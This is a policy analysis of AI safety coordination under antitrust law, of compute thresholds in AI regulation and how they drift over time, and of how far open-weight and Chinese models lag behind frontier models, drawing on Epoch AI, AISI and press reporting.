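That could change if hospitals, banks and insurers started requiring a certificate from a recognised body. A developer that was refused one would then have a much stronger antitrust case, because it would have lost customers it needed.

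One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors referred to a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In a famous example from 1980, a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states copied into law. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this campaign.

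A similar dispute has begun over Project Glasswing, the consortium through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its restricted Mythos model to look for security flaws. *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument on the website ProMarket that exclusive access for members might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But a company acting alone can generally choose its customers, so a challenger would need evidence that Anthropic and the members had agreed to keep others out.

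### The waiver that Amodei sought

Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. He didn't think officials had to take part in the conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin work on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

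They may have had different activities in mind. OpenAI probably doesn't need a waiver to discuss dangerous flaws with its competitors, but it might need one to agree with them on a maximum size for training runs. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had tried to put a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

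The Justice Department has been less hostile than Ferguson but has promised little. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team was monitoring cooperation among AI companies and open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September Stanley Woodward ran the division, and he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that he offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, and that none had asked.

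Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome clearer guidance. The Justice Department already offers "business review" letters, which tell a company whether the department would challenge a proposed plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that existing procedures gave the laboratories more room to coordinate than the debate suggested.

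The general guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. One group proposed that new guidelines protect research partnerships with up to 25 per cent of a market. That might help a few small developers work together, but a partnership of all the leading laboratories would almost certainly exceed the limit.

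Even friendly guidance is seriously limited because it describes only when the government is likely to sue companies. Customers can sue too, and those who win can recover three times their losses.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in federal court in northern California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). The plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

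The complaint claims that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Much of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded to Amodei's essay. The complaint argues that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The engineers lost in 1978 with almost exactly that defence.

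Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. They also don't think AI is harmless. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

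The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement. Companies can publicly support the same policy without promising one another anything, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own to violate Section 1. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies' products became worse or arrived later as a result.

The companies might still want protection because of the potential damages. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown makes six months of service worth 5 per cent less to them. Each loses $6, so the total is $120 million, which the law would triple to $360 million.

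SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that by 16 November the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

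### Open models as a check on the leaders

The case for open-weight models would remain even if every incumbent behaved honestly. A company that builds its business on a closed model, whose weights are secret, depends on one supplier to set the price and terms and to keep the model available. If the weights are public, the company can run the model itself or pay any of several hosts to run it.

Competition between hosts also lowers prices. Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that costs $3 in computing. If others have the weights, one host can offer the same model for $6 and another for $4. The Townhall opinion piece *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) claims that open-weight models already process more than a third of the text that businesses put through AI, but it gives no source for the figure.

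So far, open models have given Chinese companies a good deal of influence. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer describe Chinese laboratories as the default source of open-weight models worldwide. Many developers start with Alibaba's Qwen or with DeepSeek. Those companies must obey Beijing's laws and content rules, so a customer may avoid depending on an American company by using a model that the Chinese government has helped to shape.

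Published weights let outsiders examine a model without its developer's permission. A researcher can repeat a test on the same version years later, and the developer can't close the researcher's account after an embarrassing result. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by the US government's CAISI, which found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than American ones and that their safeguards were far easier to bypass with prompts.

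Evaluators can learn less from weights about how a developer behaved while building the model. An evaluator inside the company could watch the training and read accident reports, which nobody can do from a downloaded file. Finding a flaw also doesn't remove it from copies other people already have.

The argument about defenders is strongest for organisations that no consortium would think to invite. A small water utility with its own ageing software may be the only organisation able to check that software for flaws. If it is outside Project Glasswing, it can't use Mythos for this, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending the code to anyone.

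But the same model would help an attacker. Suppose it finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 hospitals use, and hospitals take 30 days to install updates. If the developer publishes the model immediately, attackers have at least 30 days to exploit the flaw. If the program's maker gets the model two months before it is published, most hospitals can install a fix before attackers have the model. Restricted access therefore works best for widely used software with a responsible maker, and does much less for the utility's home-made system.

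### A safe harbour in return for open weights

Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a trade between the leading laboratories and the public. Congress would create a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. Laboratories that used it could cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation without fear of antitrust suits. In return, they would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

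The schedule matters because American companies now release open weights when they choose, so developers can't plan around the next version. Leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Under the proposal, they could work together to protect their newest models, and everyone else would get "a wider and more dynamic AI ecosystem underneath, built on American technology".

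This would replace some of the capability that newcomers lost when the laboratories began defending jointly against distillation. A newcomer might start from a strong, legally released American model instead of copying answers from a closed one.

The laboratories may not want the deal. If Kanter and Woodward are right, laboratories can already share warnings about theft without special protection, so they would be giving up valuable weights for something they largely have. The safe harbour would be more useful to them if it blocked private lawsuits or also covered agreements on pace, but it would then look more like the exemption that Ferguson attacked.

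The evaluation would also need careful design, because if an evaluator approved a dangerous model, nobody could recall the weights once they were public. The laboratory shouldn't choose the evaluator, since a laboratory that preferred to keep its weights secret might want its model to fail.

### Replies to the case against gatekeepers

Supporters of regulation say they have already dealt with the burden on small companies. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That threshold answers much of the complaint about start-ups, but less of the complaint that established companies write rules to suit themselves. Investors in a small company will also consider what it would have to pay once it grew past the threshold.

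Those who prefer industry bodies propose admitting any developer that meets published criteria, such as the qualifying score in Hassabis's plan, so that nobody could reject a developer for being a competitor. The Associated Press case shows why that would help in court. The steel-pipe case shows the weakness of open admission, since anyone who joined could vote and the vote still kept plastic pipes out. Developers with the most staff to send to meetings could still shape the tests.

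Others argue that some capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to release without a check. Amodei wanted the government to require tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. That accusation is weaker against this part of his plan than against the waiver, because officials would decide which models to block and could block Anthropic's too.

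This answer would probably satisfy many people who distrust incumbents. One U.S. Chamber of Commerce contributor opposed an exemption because they preferred advance government regulation. The answer is weaker for people who think open models make everyone safer. To persuade them, supporters of a block would have to show that a particular model helps attackers more than defenders, and that attackers can't get an equally good one elsewhere.

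### Has the cost of compliance kept anyone out?

Nobody appears to have documented a company that gave up building a frontier model because of safety rules. AI Central predicts that smaller developers will face heavy costs, but gives no figures and names no company. The laws are very new, and anyone they deterred may have started a different business without announcing it.

Competition doesn't yet look weak. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson called it "pretty ferocious" in August 2026 and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. He worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

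But compliance could become a bigger obstacle as models become cheaper to train. If safety work costs $5 million and the training run costs $70 million, the rules add about 7 per cent to the cost of training. If better methods cut the training cost to $7 million and the safety work costs the same, the rules add 71 per cent. The increase would be largest for a company that spends $50,000 adapting an open-weight model, if a court decided that the original training run counted towards the company's total.

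Outside evaluation could be the largest expense. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A smaller developer would presumably need to spend far less, but a law that required spending close to that amount would exclude almost everyone except the current leaders.

Critics would have a much stronger case if they found a funded developer with a credible plan who abandoned a frontier model after a rule took effect, or a qualified applicant whom a standards body refused. Regulators could help by publishing what developers of different sizes spend on compliance, which would show whether smaller ones spend a much larger share of their budgets on it.

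## Does a fixed threshold keep catching the right developers?

A law's fixed threshold catches different developers over time, and those it catches bear the cost of compliance. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in October 2023, no model on the market had used that much, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first known model to exceed that threshold.

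As training runs grow, a fixed threshold can start to cover developers that are far behind the leaders. It can also start to miss models as capable as the ones that first worried legislators, because better methods let developers train them with less compute. Raising the threshold exempts the developers that are behind, but it also exempts more of these efficient models.

### How many models will cross the line

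Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models above each threshold up to 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of AI models and calls a model notable if, for example, it set a new record, drew many citations or cost a great deal to train.

The projection starts with the largest training run of each year. Its size depends on the money spent on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. The year's other models are spread below it in roughly the pattern that has held since 2010, with a few runs near the top and many much smaller ones. Finally, the projection draws a year's worth of models from that pattern and counts those above the threshold.

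If recent trends continue, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and annual releases of notable models grow by 18 per cent a year. Epoch AI also tried two more extreme scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
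| Aggressive | about $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

A threshold that caught one known model in February 2025 would catch 61 by 2030 even in the conservative scenario, where spending levels off after disappointing progress. Raising it to 10^27 wouldn't help for long. Models would begin to cross the new threshold about a year after they began to cross the old one, and the median projection puts more than 100 models above it by 2030.

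The counts could be too low because they treat a base model and the versions its developer trains from it as one model, and a law that counted each version would catch more. They could also be too high because they don't account for developers changing their plans to avoid regulation. A company that expected to finish at 1.1 × 10^26 might well stop a little early.

A separate forecast from April 2025, which used the same database, produced similar results. It modelled how each year's releases would be distributed by training compute and counted those above each threshold. Its 90 per cent intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's median path, which rises from 80 models in 2028 to 235 in 2030, would at that point be near the top of the 10^26 interval.

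### Counting models whose developers won't say

The number of models that used at least 10^25 operations is quite uncertain. Epoch AI lists 33 that it believes did, and 22 more that it couldn't confidently rule out. The list stops around the middle of 2025, and there appears to be no reliable public count since then.

Twelve developers built the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. The number of developers covered by a law may therefore grow more slowly than the number of models. But the twelve already include Aramco, the Saudi oil company, whose Metabrain model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Aramco offered it in Europe, regulators would presume under the AI Act that it could match the most advanced models in the world.

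Developers no longer publish the training compute of most closed models. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 figures as high-precision and ten as speculative. For many closed language models, researchers estimate compute from test scores. They plot scores against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that a model with a given score probably used.

They tested this method on models whose true figures they already had. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. For Claude Opus 4, the plausible range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell from this estimate whether the model crossed the American threshold.

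A regulator can demand the real figure from a developer it already knows about. Secrecy is a bigger problem for legislators and researchers, who can't check whether a threshold is catching the intended developers.

### The same capability for less compute

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years.

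Epoch AI reports that published estimates of *r* range from 1.8 to 5.3, with wide margins of error, and that projections are even less certain. The table includes both ends of that range, a middle value of 3, and a value of 6, which is slightly above it.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
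| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At each of these rates, a newcomer can match a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations and stay under the American threshold within the first year. The European threshold covers the newcomer for longer, with estimates ranging from 17 months to nearly four years. After two years, the newcomer still needs slightly more computation than the European threshold at the threefold rate, but only about a quarter of that threshold at the sixfold rate.

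The money needed falls too. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million. Starting from that figure, a threefold yearly improvement would reduce the money needed to $7.8 million in two years. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing every year, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, it would fall to about $4.6 million.

These calculations assume that one rate applies to everything a model can do. A method that makes training on mathematics three times as efficient may help much less with knowledge of biology, and some methods may work well only in very large runs. The table gives a reasonable idea of how fast a threshold goes out of date, but a regulator can't use it to predict when a particular dangerous ability will take little compute to develop.

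### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

The work that a reasoning model such as o1 does to answer each question doesn't count as training. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that nearly every major law on frontier AI was based on the belief that bigger pre-training runs were the main source of progress. He cited reports that the leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large runs, though he noted that experts disagreed about whether pre-training had reached a limit. His argument doesn't depend on whether it had, because if reasoning adds capability on top of pre-training, two models on the same side of a threshold can differ greatly in capability.

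Counting the computation at the time of use wouldn't solve this. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about a third as much computation to process a fragment in use as it did in training. A short answer of 500 fragments therefore takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and one that needs 50,000 fragments of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16. If Europe added computation in use to the training total, this model would cross the threshold after about 200 million long answers, while an equally capable model with few customers might never cross it.

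The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and Caputo thought regulators would have to stretch these words quite far to include the computation a model uses to reason when it runs.

Reinforcement learning counts as training, and the American definitions include it, but a fairly small amount can greatly improve a model's mathematics or coding, so its capability rises much faster than its total compute. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the extra computation they use when answering may change the relationship between scores and training compute. Judging by their small size, it thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably all below 10^25, which would put them under both the European and American thresholds.

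Distillation also weakens the link, because the student model gets part of its capability from compute that someone else used. The Center for Data Innovation also points to pruning, in which a developer removes the less useful parts of a large model and keeps much of its behaviour. In both cases, the small model's own training run is a poor guide to what it can do.

### What goes into the total

A threshold also depends on what the law tells developers to count. When Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the only public guidelines they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that would have to do the counting. The Forum recommended leaving out repeated work and abandoned versions. Casper and his coauthors wanted to count everything a developer spends on a project, because companies would move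 work into any exempt category.

The difference can decide whether a law applies. The figures below are for an invented project.

| Work on the project | Operations | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| Work repeated after crashes | 0.4 × 10^25 | no | yes |
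| Trial models and abandoned versions | 2.0 × 10^25 | no | yes |
| Training a larger "teacher" model to distil from | 1.5 × 10^25 | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **7.2 × 10^25** | **1.11 × 10^26** |

The developer is well below the American threshold on the narrow count but is a frontier developer on the full count. The FRONTIER Act's wording seems closer to the narrow count, because it includes the original run and later training but doesn't mention abandoned versions or teacher models.

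Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as a real example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the model cost less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 learned. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so most of R1's compute may already be included in V3's figure. This overlap would make it hard to decide where one project ended and the other began.

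Under the same principles, a developer that downloads an open-weight model wouldn't have to count the compute used to train it, because that figure is often unknown and everyone else can download the model too. A small company that fine-tunes a giant model would then stay under the threshold, whereas the federal bill leaves that question open. But the exemption would also give a large developer a reason to publish a half-finished model, download it and continue training without counting the earlier compute. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by counting the compute behind any model the same developer released in, say, the previous six months.

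They would also exempt work that only makes a model safer, such as training it to refuse criminal requests, so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to skip it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. Some exemptions would be hard to judge, because training that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful.

Casper and colleagues recommend setting separate thresholds for compute and cost and covering any model that meets either one. A developer facing only a compute threshold could avoid it by paying people to write text, which is expensive but uses no compute. If the only threshold were cost, the developer could generate text with a model instead, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. New York's original bill covered only models that met both thresholds, which made it easier to avoid because a developer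 needed to stay under just one.

### Who can change the figure

Everyone involved seems to accept that a compute threshold will need updating. Casper and colleagues suggest revising it every three or six months, but no existing law provides for revisions nearly that often.

California requires only an annual reassessment of its threshold, as the Center for Data Innovation explains. A recommended change has no effect until the legislature amends the law. That protects developers from sudden changes, but an amendment can take a year or more.

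The European Commission has more power. Under *Article 51*, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds as technology develops. These acts change details of a law without a new law, so the Commission could raise or lower the figure fairly quickly.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July that it planned to brief governments in September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI puts the two large models from the French developer Mistral at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, so a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would exclude both. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was not defending French or German companies, also supported a revision.

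In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and gave a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Those priorities help developers just above the threshold more than regulators worried about small, capable models below it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although it expected to begin enforcing the rules in August and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

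The EU amended the AI Act in July, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the changes did not suspend or delay the existing duties for general-purpose models. A September copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the compute threshold as 10^25. As of September, no government appears to have used an updating power to change a compute threshold. New York changed its definition by amending the law itself, but kept the 10^26 threshold.

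The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The official would have to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, leave out the rest, and take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, meeting those criteria would require a lower compute threshold, which the official couldn't set.

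The bill requires a review of the threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the official did only the minimum, a change could take two and a half years. In that time, the largest training run would become about 45 times as large on Epoch AI's median trend, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 16 if efficiency improved threefold each year. The official could raise the threshold to account for larger runs, but only Congress could lower it to account for more efficient ones.

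| | Who can change the figure | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after an annual reassessment | Either | Whenever it passes an amendment |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Either | The Commission largely decides |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Under Secretary, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years, then at least 180 days' notice |

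### Lines that move with the leaders

A relative threshold adjusts automatically as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A threshold could also cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run keeps the number of models it covers fairly steady. The April 2025 forecast gave a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI projected 11 such models in 2030 if the past trend continued, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. So even a relative threshold could cover many models if many companies could afford runs close to the largest. A rule covering only the top ten models would avoid that, but it would always cover ten, even if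 only three were impressive.

It is harder for a developer to know in advance whether a relative line will cover it. Suppose the largest run so far used 4 × 10^27 operations, so the line is at 4 × 10^26. A developer starts a run of 5 × 10^26 and prepares to comply. Before the run finishes, a competitor releases a model that used 8 × 10^27 operations, the line doubles, and the developer no longer qualifies. The line can never fall, because the largest run to date never gets smaller, so a developer that is safely below the line when it starts a run will still be below it at the end.

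The developer also has to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a threshold each January for all runs that begin that year. Developers would then know which threshold applies to them, and the regulator could update it without a new law.

A more serious objection to a relative threshold is that a training run can fall below it and still be just as dangerous. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, today's largest will be less than a tenth of the record in about 18 months. Another developer could then repeat it without counting as a frontier developer. If the original model could help someone make a biological weapon, so could the copy. A relative threshold is a good way to find the developers most likely to produce something new, but it misses others who can produce something dangerous.

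### Testing the model or counting the money

A capability-based threshold could catch that copy, as well as a distilled model or a small one that reasons well. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's testing office, to write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. The capability level for a particular danger could stay fixed while the tests improved.

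Developers could not easily tell in advance whether such a definition covered them. Caputo notes that scaling laws let companies forecast a model's general performance from its compute and data, but models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted. A developer could budget for tests at several stages of training, but when ordering the chips it couldn't be sure what those tests would show.

Regulators also have to choose which models to test. Caputo argued that the EU's compute threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because regulators don't have the staff to test every general-purpose model. They would probably watch a few well-known companies and rely on the threshold for everyone else. A definition that includes small developers may still miss them if nobody tests their models.

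An entity-based threshold on spending is the easiest for a developer to plan around. On the first day of each month, the FRONTIER Act adds up the previous 36 months of AI spending. A company that starts spending $30 million a month on AI passes $1 billion in its thirty-fourth month, and it can predict this years ahead. Once it also has enough revenue and a model above the compute threshold, it has at least 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

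But a spending threshold misses cheap models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded. The newcomer that matched an older 10^26-FLOP model for $4.6 million would have spent less than 0.5 per cent of the bill's threshold.

| Type of line | Number covered as the industry grows | Cheap model that matches an older frontier model | Can the developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Rises quickly | Missed once methods improve enough | Yes, if the counting rules are clear |
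| Relative compute | Fairly steady | Missed | Yes if it is below the line, or if the regulator sets the figure in advance |
| Fixed capability | Rises as the capability spreads | Caught, if someone tests it | Only roughly |
| Spending | Rises with investment | Missed | Yes, usually long before |

A legislature that mainly wants to oversee the leading companies could use a spending threshold, plus a relative compute threshold to cover a developer that makes an unusually large run on a small budget. It would also need fixed capability tests if it wanted to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm. Regulators could test any model they can buy access to or download, whatever it cost to train, but for the $4.6 million model, those tests would come after its release.

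## How quickly do followers and open-weight releases catch up?

A group of leading developers can decide how to handle a dangerous capability only while nobody outside the group has it. How long they have depends on the capability lag, the time between the leaders reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Most published estimates put the closest followers three to nine months behind.

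### Measuring the lag

The broadest measurements use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the open models were 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

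Epoch AI used a rather generous test for catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the open model's actual index score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind at release. But its plausible scores ranged from 148 to 159, so by the generous test it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

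Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The lag for open models is shorter, probably in part because some of the best open models in those years came from Meta, an American company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months before it.

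AISI then ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Together the two tests gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that this lag didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April.

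Estimates of the lag were slightly longer by autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

The nine-month figure is a projection. In late November, Tom's Hardware took Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag and suggested that chip rules and defences against distillation could stretch it to nine months. Tom's Hardware also described Epoch AI's October result, which covered only cyber tasks, as if it applied to intelligence in general.

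| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models and earlier closed ones, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
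| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

### Why the figures differ

A follower can be much further behind in some subjects than in others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI had also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed models.

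Developers can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, and suspects that developers of open models tune more for public benchmarks. If so, the measured lag is too short. Other errors make it too long. AISI, for example, probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

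Most of these studies date a model from its public release, but leading American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. In a December 2026 article, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added two months to the American lead for this reason. The two months are the writer's own estimate, based partly on evidence that Chinese laboratories release models sooner after finishing them.

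The size of the gap also depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leaders were where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to get to where the leaders are now. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. But by then the best closed model scored 60. A group that has just built something dangerous needs the forward-looking figure, which nobody can measure until a follower catches up.

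The lag has varied too much for an average to be reliable. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on a set of unusual machine-learning problems and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it had not fully caught up.

### What followers take from the leaders

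If followers rely on the leaders for much of their progress, the lag would depend on what the leaders do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how big the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers produce with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage.

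Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders.

Followers probably don't catch up through their own inventions. DeepSeek has produced some very good ideas for saving compute, but testing ideas takes compute too, and the leaders can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes. Chinese developers don't lack talent, though. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference.

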